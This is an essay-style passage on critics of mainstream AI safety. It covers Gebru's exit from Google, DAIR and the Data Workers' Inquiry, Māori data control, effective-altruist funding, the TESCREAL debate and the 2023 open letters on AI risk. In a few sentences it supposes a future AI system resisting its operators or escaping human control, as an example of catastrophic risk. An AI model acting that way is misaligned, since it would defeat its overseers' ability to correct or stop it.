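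Gebru and her colleagues submitted the paper for Google's internal review on 7 October 2020, and the company approved it the next day. In late November Megan Kacholia, a vice president, told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru replied that she would take her name off if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and how, and set up a more open process for future papers. If not, she would work with the company on a date for her departure. She also wrote to an internal mailing list for women, calling Google's diversity programmes a waste of time.

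Google ended Gebru's employment at once. In an email to staff, Dean wrote that the authors had not allowed the two weeks Google required for review. He said reviewers from several departments had then found that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" (quoted in Fortune, 2020) because it ignored too much relevant research. According to Dean, Gebru had threatened to resign unless Google met her conditions, and Google refused and accepted her resignation.

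Gebru said Google had fired her. She had asked to negotiate "a last date" after she returned from a holiday, but she lost access to her email before she got back (*MIT Technology Review*, 2020). According to her posts, quoted by NDTV, Google told her that it respected her decision to leave and that parts of her email to the women's list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

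The two accounts agree on most of the events. Gebru said she might leave, but she attached a condition and asked to discuss the timing. Google chose the date and gave the second email as a reason for acting immediately. "Resignation" describes this poorly, although a company does not have to accept an employee's terms.

The reasons for blocking the paper are harder to establish. According to Vice, an open letter from Gebru's supporters used Google's review data to show that 41 per cent of approvals came after the deadline. If so, Google did not normally enforce the two-week rule. Outsiders cannot easily check the charge about missing research. The published paper discusses smaller models and tools for measuring energy use, but it came out months after the dispute and may differ from the October draft.

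The paper was not especially radical either. Language Log's *Stochastic parrots* reproduces a *Wired* report in which an outside academic called it "middle of the road". Dean had known about it since October. Critics suspected a commercial motive because Google was already using a language model in its search engine. That is plausible, and Kacholia said product leaders were among those who objected, but no public document shows what determined Google's decision.

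About 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,300 outsiders signed a letter condemning the company's treatment of Gebru. Some months later Google also dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had led the AI ethics team with Gebru and had allegedly used software to search the company's files for evidence about the case. Dean then announced changes to the way Google handled departures and reviewed papers on sensitive topics. A company that can veto papers is a poor place to research whether its own products do harm, although Google could defend its reviews on the grounds that most companies review what their employees publish.

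### An institute outside the companies

Gebru launched DAIR on 2 December 2021, exactly a year after leaving Google, as an independent, "community-rooted" institute to counter the influence of large technology companies. It began with $3.7 million from the Ford, MacArthur and Rockefeller foundations, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundations. The "Distributed" in its name refers to its staff, who work from several countries and do not have to move to a technology hub. Alex Hanna, a sociologist who had publicly supported Gebru at Google, left the company to join her.

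One of DAIR's first projects used satellite photographs to study South African townships, the areas where the apartheid government had forced Black people to live. Official statistics put townships and wealthy suburbs in the same category of formal housing, which made it hard to compare how they had developed since apartheid. Raesetje Sefala, a South African researcher and DAIR's first fellow, worked on a dataset that separated the two. A local researcher had noticed the gap in the official categories, as Buolamwini had with the test photographs.

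DAIR has also argued directly against extinction-focused priorities in a reply to the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training, and Gebru has done so in a paper on what she and Émile Torres call the TESCREAL ideologies. Professional researchers wrote both, so DAIR's claim to set research agendas differently rests more on projects in which affected people do the research themselves.

### The Data Workers' Inquiry

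The fullest example is the Data Workers' Inquiry, which DAIR ran with the Weizenbaum Institute and the Technical University of Berlin. Data workers label training data, check what AI systems produce and moderate posts on social media. Many work for outsourcing firms or find tasks through online platforms, so the companies that use their work don't employ them. The sociologist Milagros Miceli led the project, which began in August 2023 and published its first results in July 2024.

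Miceli, Dinika and colleagues (2025) describe how the project worked in *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers' Epistemic Authority in AI Research*. They borrowed the idea from Karl Marx, who in 1880 published 100 questions for French workers about their conditions because he believed only workers could describe them fully. The organisers recruited 25 data workers from Syria, Lebanon, Venezuela, Colombia, Brazil, Nigeria, Kenya, Germany, France and Spain. Each signed up for 50 to 70 hours over two or three months at €35 an hour, about what a new researcher earns at a German university. If all 25 worked the planned hours, they earned between €44,000 and €61,000 in total.

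The organisers trained the workers in research methods and gave each an adviser. Each worker or small group then chose a question, interviewed or surveyed colleagues and decided how to present the results. The workers managed a separate budget for each inquiry, which covered paying interviewees and hiring illustrators or film-makers. Local lawyers checked each piece before publication because many workers had signed confidentiality agreements. The workers kept ownership of what they made. By 2025 they had produced 21 works, including reports, podcasts, comics and films.

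The questions came about in different ways. Three moderators in Germany, who checked Facebook and Instagram posts for the outsourcing company Telus Digital, already had a works council and clear grievances. They adapted Marx's questionnaire to their job and used it to interview colleagues for a podcast. Because they named both Telus and Meta, which owns the two platforms, the producers disguised their voices and recorded them in German, in case their accents in English identified them.

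Botlhokwa Ranta had moderated Meta's content in Nairobi for another outsourcing firm, Sama. She joined with three co-workers, but the group disagreed about what to investigate and split up. Ranta chose to study migrant women at Sama, whose visas tied them to the job and left them more exposed to abuse, including sexual violence. Going back over the interviews distressed her so much that the organisers brought in a trauma therapist. She also learned that dismissed migrant workers were stranded in Nairobi, and a fund she helped set up paid for 11 women to get passports and fly home.

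Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, a Venezuelan living in Colombia, finds data work through several online platforms. She consulted other workers in Facebook and WhatsApp groups while writing an animated film about their lives. They decided together not to name the platforms.

### What the workers reported

The main complaints about pay were wage theft and insecurity. Miceli and colleagues cite earlier research on how platforms and outsourcing firms withhold money. Some don't pay for training, breaks or overtime. Clients on some platforms can reject finished work and pay nothing for it, and workers may have to reach a minimum balance before they can withdraw their earnings.

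Fasica Gebrekidan's report for the project described mental illness and drug dependency among African content moderators. Outside the project, lawyers in a Kenyan court case filed a psychiatrist's diagnoses of post-traumatic stress disorder for more than 140 people who had moderated Facebook posts at Sama. Because these people were suing over their treatment, the figure does not measure how common the condition is among all moderators, but it is strong evidence that the work can cause serious harm.

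The inquiries are similarly limited, because every worker-researcher had to be involved in organising at some level, partly because people with such experience knew how to handle the risk of retaliation. Workers who were content with their jobs, or too frightened to complain, had little chance of taking part. Each inquiry also used its own questions, so nobody can combine the answers to estimate an average wage or injury rate. The method is good at reaching people whom confidentiality agreements would keep out of an ordinary survey, and at finding problems that an outsider might not think to ask about. A researcher could follow up Ranta's findings about visas, for example, by using a random sample to test how widespread the problem is.

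It is also hard to say who speaks for data workers. Some moderators in Kenya considered themselves technology workers, while moderators in Germany insisted they were data workers because their decisions helped to train AI. A group of platform workers did not want to be counted with moderators because they thought moderators had better legal protection. One worker-researcher supported free-market policies and criticised socialism, which troubled organisers who had built the project on Marx's ideas. Miceli and colleagues report all this and ask whether they had assumed too much about workers' politics.

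Before any worker joined, the organisers had chosen working conditions as the subject and were committed to opposing exploitation. Within those limits the workers had real control, more than most participatory research allows. But nobody asked them to rank low pay against other dangers of AI, so the project provides no evidence on whether data workers share DAIR's view of extinction risk.

### The labour behind safety filters

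Some data work goes directly into making AI systems safer. Miceli and colleagues point out that moderators' decisions about hateful posts become training data for software that detects hate speech. Language models depend on similar labour. In January 2023 *Time* magazine reported that Sama had employed Kenyans to label passages describing child abuse, murder and torture for OpenAI, which used the labels to build a filter for such text. *Time* put their take-home pay at roughly $1.32 to $2 an hour, while Sama gave a range of $1.46 to $3.74. Mophat Okinyi and Richard Mathenge, who had worked on that contract, were on the panel at the Data Workers' Inquiry launch.

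The filter protects users from the kind of text that workers had to read to build it. A developer who measures safety by what reaches users will count the filter as a gain and leave out the injury to those workers. The broad definition of AI safety can cover them, but only if someone knows they exist and decides to include them.

### Safety as something communities do

In *Rethinking AI Safety*, Juana Catalina Becerra Sandoval and Felicia Jing (2025) draw other ideas of safety from the history of the car. They use community-based practices of road and driver safety to challenge current thinking about AI. On a community-based view, people partly work out for themselves what is safe, starting from what they know to be dangerous.

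The *Negro Motorist Green Book* is a well-known example of such a practice. Victor Hugo Green, a postal worker in Harlem, first published the guide in 1936. It listed hotels, restaurants and garages that would serve Black travellers. The dangers these travellers faced included being refused a bed in a hostile town, or worse. Even a careful engineer who counted crashes would have recorded none of these dangers.

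*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws a different lesson from the same history. (AUC is a common measure of how well a model classifies things.) The American car industry had defined road safety as better driving, stricter policing and better roads, none of which carmakers controlled. In 1965 the campaigner Ralph Nader attacked this definition in his book *Unsafe at Any Speed* and made vehicle design part of the subject. By analogy, the paper argues that AI safety should cover the whole system in which people use a model, because the best safeguard against a failure may lie outside the model.

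Both lessons are about who gets to define the problem, but they suggest different remedies. Nader's approach relies on experts and regulators who can compel a manufacturer to change its product, which no group of drivers could do by sharing advice. Community practice is better at finding dangers that experts have left out. The two can work together, as when the German moderators' complaints reached the European Parliament.

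Community knowledge is less useful for understanding disasters that have never happened. Data workers know what their work does to them, and Black motorists knew which towns to avoid, but no community has lived through an AI system escaping human control or helping someone start a pandemic. A defender of catastrophe-focused research can fairly say that nobody would study such dangers if the agenda came only from experience. On these risks, critics have to rely on the argument that the public has a right to decide.

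### Māori control of speech data

Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, shows what a community can do when it owns the data. It has decades of recordings in te reo Māori, the Māori language, and wanted software to transcribe them. In 2018 it ran a ten-day competition in which about 2,500 people read phrases aloud, producing more than 300 hours of labelled speech. Its engineers used that speech to build a speech-recognition system.

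Te Hiku considers itself the guardian of this data rather than its commercial owner. Its licence, named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori principle of guardianship, requires any use of the data to benefit Māori people. Te Hiku has also refused to sell the recordings to technology companies. Bender and colleagues had praised a related effort, Masakhane, in which African researchers and speakers build translation systems for their own languages without enormous datasets.

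Te Hiku can say who speaks for its community better than most projects can. It belongs to the *iwi*, or tribes, of the region, which existed long before the project and have their own ways of choosing leaders. The 25 data workers were selected by DAIR's team and had no such body to represent them. Few groups affected by AI have such institutions, and people rejected by a hiring program, for example, usually don't even know each other.

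Te Hiku also controls only its own archive. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-recognition system trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, including more than 1,000 hours of Māori. Te Hiku's staff objected that outsiders had again taken something Māori without asking. A licence on Te Hiku's recordings does not bind a company that can find enough speech elsewhere.

### Influence and money

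DAIR and its partners have had some success in getting workers heard. Miceli read the German moderators' demands aloud at a hearing of the European Parliament, and Fuentes Anaya also testified there. The project's online events drew thousands of viewers. In September 2025, the organisers held an international assembly of data workers in Berlin, with one day closed to outsiders (Data Workers' Inquiry, 2025). The German group has begun a second inquiry that looks beyond Europe. In September 2026, Gebru won a Right Livelihood Award for her work on concentrated power in AI.

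None of this yet shows a change in wages or in what AI laboratories study. Miceli and colleagues write that the findings have "directly informed policymakers", but the source they cite is Miceli's own account of the project. They also describe pressure from universities, which do not usually count a comic or a podcast as research. When they credited the workers as authors, other academics asked what the researchers had contributed. A young researcher who needs publications to get a job has good reason to choose a more conventional project.

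The method's cost makes it hard to expand. Lawyers, therapists, translators and advisers worked with a group of 25, and the organisers could afford no more than €35 an hour. The German podcasters also found that established institutions might not help. Their large trade union, ver.di, gave them no legal protection for the project, and they complained about this in the podcast.

DAIR and the German research ministry paid for the Data Workers' Inquiry. Independence from technology companies therefore meant relying on other funders, mainly large American foundations and a government. Supporters can reply that these funders don't sell the products under study, which removes the conflict of interest Gebru faced at Google. But data workers don't elect foundation boards and can't make them renew a grant. If a few foundations lost interest, much of this research would probably stop, even if the workers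 wanted it to continue.

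## Effective altruist funding and the TESCREAL paper

Gebru has also argued that funders shape AI research far beyond her own institute. In November 2022, the month the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, she wrote in *Wired* that effective altruism was promoting a dangerous kind of AI safety. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors. She and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, later wrote a paper tracing the donors' ideas back to eugenics. The claims about the donors' influence and the origins of their ideas need separate evidence, because either could be true without the other.

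### What Gebru says the money did

Gebru explained the funding argument in a 2023 Truthdig conversation with Torres, *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* More than ten years earlier, an acquaintance had told her that preventing a superintelligent machine from destroying humanity was the most important work there was, because even a tiny chance of it happening was enough to justify that priority. She thought this was ridiculous, but the people who believed it were on the fringe of AI research and she could avoid them.

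Then investors who shared these ideas began to finance companies that wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do almost any intellectual task a person can. By Gebru's account, Elon Musk and Peter Thiel backed DeepMind. After Google bought DeepMind, people from the same circle founded OpenAI to ensure that AGI would benefit humanity. Some OpenAI staff came to think it was not effective altruist enough and left to found Anthropic, which raised hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly from Bankman-Fried. Each company promised to protect humanity from the dangers of AGI while trying to build it. Gebru said she could no longer avoid these people and felt they were preventing her from doing her job.

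She also suggested that billionaires like the doctrine because under it their duty is to use their money and intellect to save humanity, and they can treat a complaint of racial discrimination in their own factory as a small matter. That may be true of some donors, but effective altruists also ask rich people to give money to the living poor, so the movement suits them less well than she implies.

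Gebru does not distinguish between grants and investments. A grant pays for a researcher's salary or a conference, whereas Bankman-Fried's money bought shares in Anthropic, which trains large models and sells access to them. Her argument is strongest for investments of this kind, because they helped to create the companies that now compete to build AGI. But by her own account, Google and Microsoft then took over much of the financing, and both could want a profitable product without holding a theory about the far future.

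### The FTX Future Fund and its successors

The FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's main vehicle for longtermist grants, opened in February 2022. By the end of June it had committed about $132 million to work on AI, pandemics and other causes. Its staff resigned that November as FTX collapsed, and many grantees never received the money it had promised them. FTX's bankruptcy estate tried to recover some of the money already paid out, including, according to the *Guardian*, about $5 million that the estate alleged had gone to a nonprofit buying a historic hotel, which later hosted events for effective altruists and related groups.

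AI safety research kept growing after FTX collapsed in November 2022, which shows that the field did not depend on Sam Bankman-Fried. The collapse is only a rough test of the claim that research follows money, because other wealthy donors remained and OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month, which made AI risk a public subject. It does not show how the field would manage without any effective altruist money.

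Recent announcements suggest how much money each side receives, although the figures cover different kinds of spending. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest effective altruist funder, expected to spend about $40 million over five months on a single call for technical AI safety research. That October ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, pledged $500 million over five years to Humanity AI, an average of $100 million a year. Humanity AI covers AI's effects on democracy, education, work, culture and security, so much of the money may go to projects other than research on AI harms.

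Neither figure is a total for its field, so the ratio between them isn't meaningful, but they do show that critics of the AI companies have large funders too. In October 2025 OpenAI's foundation made a much larger pledge than either, committing $25 billion to health and "AI resilience" without saying how it would divide the money or how fast it would spend it. If even a small part goes to safety research, the foundation may soon have more influence over that research than the donors Gebru wrote about in 2022.

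### How the field recruits and persuades

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, who began collaborating at Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, considered why a student decides that extinction is the problem to work on, which money alone can't explain. They treated AI safety in the narrow sense as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. They traced the origins of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety as ideas, then examined four places where members develop them and pass them on.

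Online forums and career advice came first. Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who finds her friends, career and reading in one community. She joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and follows the forums where people debate AI's effect on humanity's future. She then takes a job at a company that builds language models and spends her evenings reading safety papers on the same forums.

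The second site was forecasting, in which people estimate when AGI will arrive or how likely it is to cause a disaster. A forecast can give a moral concern a deadline. The third was research papers, which turn the concern into technical problems engineers can work on. Researchers often publish these papers on the forums, outside the usual journals. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that by building this separate system, they have avoided some of academia's faults and perhaps lost some of its strengths.

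The fourth was prize competitions, which pay outsiders to work on questions that the organisers have chosen. In September 2022, for example, the Future Fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its views on AI. An entrant could have won by showing that the danger was small, which counts against the view that the community only rewards agreement, although the fund still chose which question to reward.

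Ahmed and colleagues conclude that these activities reinforce one another. Forecasts make research seem urgent, research creates jobs, and the people who take those jobs carry the ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations. This is a better explanation than donations alone for how the field outlived the Future Fund.

The study describes one community and deliberately leaves out its rivals, so it cannot show that AI safety is unusual. Black in AI also recruits and mentors newcomers, and any new field has to do the same. Longino offers a better test, which asks whether members face serious criticism and change their views because of it. The forums are open to critics, but those who reject the community's way of estimating risk may struggle to be heard there.

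Ahmed goes further in a podcast interview, *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency*. According to the programme's description, she argues that the community depends on a sense of urgency it keeps reproducing, and that much of this urgency comes from American fear that China will build AGI first. This explanation of the race differs from Gebru and Torres's, and a government official could feel this fear without having heard of effective altruism.

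### From eugenics to AGI, step by step

Ahmed and colleagues' study appeared in April 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the internet-studies journal First Monday. The issue's editors believed that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limited what computer scientists could say in their own publications, according to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the consolidation of power*. The same issue carried *The TESCREAL Bundle*, in which Gebru and Torres asked what drives people to build AGI. "TESCREAL" is an acronym for seven sets of ideas.

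| Ideology | Central idea | A person or group associated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Technology should radically enhance human beings | Julian Huxley, later Bostrom |
| Extropianism | The first organised form of modern transhumanism, with hopes of posthuman minds in space | Max More's Extropy Institute |
| Singularitarianism | A machine that improves itself will soon far surpass human intelligence | Eliezer Yudkowsky in his early work |
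| Cosmism | Our successors should settle space and re-engineer the universe | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | People should train themselves to reason well and believe what is true | Yudkowsky and the forum LessWrong |
| Effective altruism | Evidence and calculation should guide attempts to do good | The Centre for Effective Altruism |
| Longtermism | Improving the far future is a key moral priority | Bostrom, William MacAskill |

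Gebru and Torres begin their argument with the history of eugenics, which they divide into two waves, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of their paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The first wave began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton. Its supporters tried to improve the population by encouraging people with traits they admired to have more children and preventing people they considered unfit from having any. The second wave followed advances in genetic engineering, which offered the prospect of changing human traits within one generation. Its supporters say they reject the prejudices of the first wave, but Gebru and Torres doubt this.

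Transhumanism connects the two waves of eugenics. Huxley, a biologist who was president of the British Eugenics Society, popularised the word in 1957. Torres told the Truthdig audience that first-wave eugenicists had already imagined going beyond the best possible human to a superior species. Organised transhumanists in the late 1980s and 1990s combined this hope with new technology, and Gebru and Torres argue that the other six ideologies grew out of transhumanism or became closely tied to it.

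Gebru and Torres write that the seven groups overlap heavily in membership, have some very rich supporters, and share a story in which AGI brings either paradise or extinction. They also say that the attitudes of the old eugenicists, such as racism and contempt for disabled people, remain widespread in these groups. They point to the community's interest in IQ and its support for Charles Murray, a writer known for his claims about race and intelligence.

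Gebru and Torres also argue that when companies build a product meant to do everything, it has no defined purpose, so nobody can design adequate tests of what people should and should not use it for. Such a product needs enormous amounts of data and energy, and poor and marginalised people bear much of the resulting harm. Companies that describe it as human-like can avoid blame for their own decisions. Calling the project "AI safety" also lets them appear to protect humanity while they gather power and release unsafe products. Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should build systems for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety procedures.

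Gebru and Torres argue that the TESCREAL ideologies drive the race to AGI. They accept that many people who work on AGI do not share these ideologies and may not know how close they are to such views.

### What the history can show

An idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. Galton also introduced correlation and regression, statistical methods that researchers now use to detect racial bias in lending. If a future system could resist its operators and kill people, that danger would exist regardless of who first worried about it.

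People outside the TESCREAL bundle also feared that machines would escape human control. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces this fear to a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, decades before the organised transhumanist movement. The philosopher Seth Lazar has objected that the TESCREAL story is polemical and leaves out other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that what counts as polemical is a matter of opinion, but did not address the missing history.

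Gebru and Torres raise two difficult cases, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped create modern machine learning and now warn that AI might cause human extinction. In the Truthdig conversation, Gebru said that neither had belonged to the TESCREAL bundle. She attributed Hinton's change of mind partly to a former student who had co-founded OpenAI, and Bengio's to talks with Max Tegmark, who runs an organisation that works on existential risk. She compared these changes of mind to religious conversion. Contact with believers may have influenced both men, but it could also have introduced them to a good argument, so a critic has to examine the argument to decide between these explanations.

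*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) describes the genealogy as an attack on both the moral and the intellectual legitimacy of alignment research. The moral attack does not require the predictions of danger to be false. A Black or disabled person might still reasonably object if people who ranked human beings by intelligence were deciding what a good future looks like.

The history also helps explain what some writers mean by "existential risk". Torres pointed out that Bostrom's first paper on the subject, from 2002, defined it in transhumanist terms. One category was a future in which human life continues but never develops into "posthumanity". Someone who does not want humanity to become something else would not consider that a disaster, let alone one comparable to extinction. Gebru and Torres are right that this part of the concept depends on a contested ideal. But people can fear extinction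 without sharing that ideal, and as the cost-benefit argument showed, they can act on that fear without being longtermists.

### Whether the seven belong together

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an article for *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, the writer Ozy Brennan objects to the grouping. Brennan accuses Torres of treating people who hold one of the seven views as if they held them all. An effective altruist may worry about advanced AI without wanting to live forever or settle other planets. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist, although the label implies that he is allied with them.

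The TESCREAL acronym also has critics on the left. In an essay, James Hughes, who directs the futurist think tank the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the neuroscientist Eli Sennesh argued that the acronym lumps together incompatible philosophies and resembles a conspiracy theory about a Silicon Valley cabal. They returned to it in the 2025 Bungacast episode *Are we living in fast times*, where they discussed possible alternatives to "bourgeois futurism". They want a left-wing politics that keeps some of transhumanism's hopes, which the label makes hard to defend.

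Gebru and Torres say they invented the acronym TESCREAL to save space, because listing one person after another's connections to the different movements made the paper unreadable. Bostrom, for example, is a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, helped to found longtermism and had close ties to the rationalists and effective altruists. His institute at Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Gebru and Torres also say that members of the different groups attend the same conferences and join each other's movements.

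This is a good answer to the charge of conspiracy, because the links are public and the paper's argument does not depend on a secret plan. Brennan concedes that outsiders can learn something from the label. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay causes deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will largely determine the future and that intelligent beings descended from us should spread through space. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about most things but share a belief in voting. Torres goes further on DAIR's page about the paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, calling the futures that effective altruists and AI accelerationists want "more or less identical".

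That may fairly describe some leading figures, but it hides the disagreement that matters most for policy, which is whether to halt the research or speed it up. The acronym is also a poor name for a doctrine. In the same Truthdig conversation, Gebru said that rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists do not have to be transhumanists, but that the whole bundle shares an interest in maximising some kind of utility. Torres then said that a person can be a transhumanist, an effective altruist or even a longtermist without being a utilitarian. If both are right, neither transhumanism nor utilitarianism unites the seven. They are connected by history, friendships and some common funders, but these connections do not show what a particular member believes.

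It is also unclear how many AI safety researchers hold any of these views. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports 17 interviews with experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked how a catastrophe might happen, which research would reduce the risk most and what mistakes the community had made. The experts were divided, but the questions did not cover posthuman life, space or population ethics. Brennan says that many people who work on AI have never heard of the seven ideologies, but gives no figures. A short anonymous survey of authors at safety conferences could settle much of the question.

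### How widespread the attitudes are

The evidence for persistent prejudice consists mostly of examples, some of them serious. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a 1996 email in which he used a racial slur and wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people. Torres cites leading longtermists who quoted Murray with approval, and a 1980s book in which Peter Singer, a philosopher who inspired effective altruism, argued that killing some disabled newborns could be justified. The *Guardian* reported in 2024 that one conference at the former hotel had drawn a self-described "liberal eugenicist" and speakers with racist connections.

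These examples show that some prominent people in these movements have expressed such views, but they cannot establish that the views are "widespread". Torres said that discriminatory remarks "sort of pop up everywhere" once one starts looking. A search of any movement with thousands of members and decades of online archives would find some offensive remarks. A researcher would need to compare these communities with similar ones, such as other technology workers or academic philosophers, and nobody in this dispute has done so.

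The claim on DAIR's page that these attitudes result in systems that harm marginalised groups is weaker still. The products in Gender Shades were narrow commercial services, and they failed on darker-skinned women without anybody trying to build AGI. "Stochastic Parrots" had explained biased language models by how developers collect and filter text. Neither case requires the builders to believe in eugenics. Prejudice might affect whether a company notices such failures or cares about them, but a homogeneous staff and a tight deadline can have the same effect.

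Other critics have since built on the paper. *Whose Safety?* (2026) says it is "no surprise" that a field with roots in eugenics does not consider anti-Black discrimination catastrophic enough to address. A simpler explanation is that researchers who rank harms by the number of deaths will put discrimination low, whatever they think about race. Critics can object to that ranking without proving what motivates it.

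### Whether the ideas lead to extreme acts

Torres left longtermism partly after reading about utopian movements that became violent. Torres thinks those movements combined a vision of paradise with the belief that good ends can justify terrible means, and that longtermism does too. Bostrom once wrote that, seen from far enough away, even the worst disasters of the twentieth century are "mere ripples". Torres worries that someone who thinks this way will neglect present suffering, or will harm people now for the sake of trillions who may live later.

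Brennan replies that longtermists discuss shocking thought experiments, as many moral philosophers do, but rarely act on them. Large effective altruist funders divide their money between present and future people, and 80,000 Hours advises its readers against harmful jobs. When a calculation implies that people should be killed to lower extinction risk by a minute amount, philosophers in these movements treat the result as a paradox to solve, not as advice. Brennan sees the real dispute as factual. If AI may cause extinction within 30 years, it deserves priority, and if not, climate change may matter more.

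This is persuasive about most effective altruists, who give to charity and change careers. It is less reassuring about those with unusual power, because one such person who follows the argument to its conclusion can do great damage. Bankman-Fried committed an enormous fraud while giving to longtermist causes. Brennan points out that the movement condemned it and that any large movement contains wrongdoers. Both points are true, but they leave open whether his moral reasoning made the fraud easier to justify.

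Brennan also attacks Torres's call to slow or completely halt technological innovation, asking what would then happen to premature babies who need ventilators. The question is fair to put to Torres but has little bearing on the paper, because Gebru and Torres could be right about AGI even if Torres were wrong about economic growth.

### General-purpose systems and the language of safety

The case for defined tasks can be made without the history of eugenics, because a goal that researchers define differently gives their field little direction. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites Gebru and Torres among the researchers who question the motives behind AGI, but it also objects that researchers cannot agree on what AGI is.

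The better engineering argument is about testing, and Gebru's own audit illustrates it. A gender classifier performs one task, so she and Buolamwini could collect faces whose correct labels were known and count the mistakes. No comparable test exists for a product that its maker sells for any purpose. Developers test general models for particular dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, but a good result is weak evidence about uses that nobody has thought of.

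Systems with a defined task can also be unsafe. Police have used face recognition, for example, to arrest the wrong people. General models have become useful for many kinds of work, so to justify giving them up, Gebru and Torres would have to show that narrower systems could replace them or that general models do more harm than good. Some of their opponents would also support giving up general models. According to Brennan, Torres favours a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is close to what Yudkowsky wants for different reasons.

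The charge that "safety" language helps companies evade accountability is also separate from the genealogy. Gebru cited OpenAI, which announced a large team to align future superintelligent systems although Kenyan workers had suffered lasting psychological harm from filtering text for ChatGPT. This example shows that a company can spend heavily on one meaning of safety while neglecting another, but it would take internal documents or testimony to establish that OpenAI talked about superintelligence in order to hide the workers' injuries. A regulator can address the neglect without proving a motive by requiring any company that claims to build safe AI to report its data workers' injuries along with the results of its tests for catastrophic risk.

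## The open letters on AI risk and the charge of distraction

Gebru's complaint that OpenAI was planning for superintelligence while its data workers suffered is a version of the distraction argument, the claim that focusing on existential risk takes attention, money or political effort away from present harms. Critics had made this argument for years, but it became a public quarrel in the spring of 2023, when well-known people signed two open letters about the dangers of future AI systems.

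### The pause letter and its critics

The Future of Life Institute, Max Tegmark's organisation, published the earlier letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, in March 2023. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. They asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda, take over every job and perhaps one day outnumber and replace humans, and said that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions. They also criticised an "out-of-control race" between laboratories.

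During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outsiders to audit. The signatories also wanted new regulators, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm caused by AI and public money for technical safety research. But the institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that the pause would not affect systems already on the market. The pause alone would have done nothing for people those systems were harming.

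The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots" as evidence that AI poses profound risks, in the same footnote as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bender, Gebru, Mitchell and their co-author Angelina McMillan-Major did not welcome this. In a reply that DAIR (2023) published on 31 March, they agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarking, but said the letter addressed none of the harms AI systems were already causing: worker exploitation, mass data theft, the spread of synthetic media that reproduces oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also objected to the phrase "powerful digital minds" because it makes the software seem responsible for what its builders do.

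The four wanted laws that would force companies to label synthetic media, disclose their training data and model designs, and answer for what their products generate. They thought the academics who had signed the letter were no better placed to decide than technology executives, since Silicon Valley funded much of the academics' work. They wanted the people most affected to have a say, including migrants under automated border surveillance, artists, gig workers and the workers traumatised by filtering text. This is the community-centred demand, though the four did not propose how these people would take part.

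Their charge that the letter addressed no present harm was partly unfair, because the signatories mentioned propaganda and their liability proposal would have helped people AI had already injured. But they said nothing about data workers, artists or discrimination. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes Mitchell, who had moved to the AI company Hugging Face: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

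Reuters also reported that Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* put the foundation's 2021 gift at about $4.2 million, the largest the institute listed. Some early signatures were fake, including one in the name of Xi Jinping, and the institute began checking new ones. The letter eventually had 31,810 signatures, and the donation does not explain why so many people signed.

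### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation in San Francisco, published the other letter on 30 May. It is a single 22-word sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories include Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

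Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, explained in MIT Technology Review's *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* (2023) that the centre wrote "extinction" because "existential risk" means different things to different people, although many of the signatories also worried about other risks. Jenna Burrell, research director at Data & Society, told the magazine that such talk was a way to "skim over" the present, and that it suggested nobody had yet seen serious harm. The centre had tried to prevent that reading by saying in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that it was crucial to address the harms people were already suffering, but far more people read the one-sentence statement than the press release.

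| Document | Harms named | Who is responsible | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | Propaganda, lost jobs, loss of control | Laboratories racing each other | A six-month pause, audits, regulators, liability |
| DAIR, March 2023 | Exploited workers, stolen data, synthetic media, concentrated power | Companies that build and deploy AI | Disclosure, accountability, a say for affected people |
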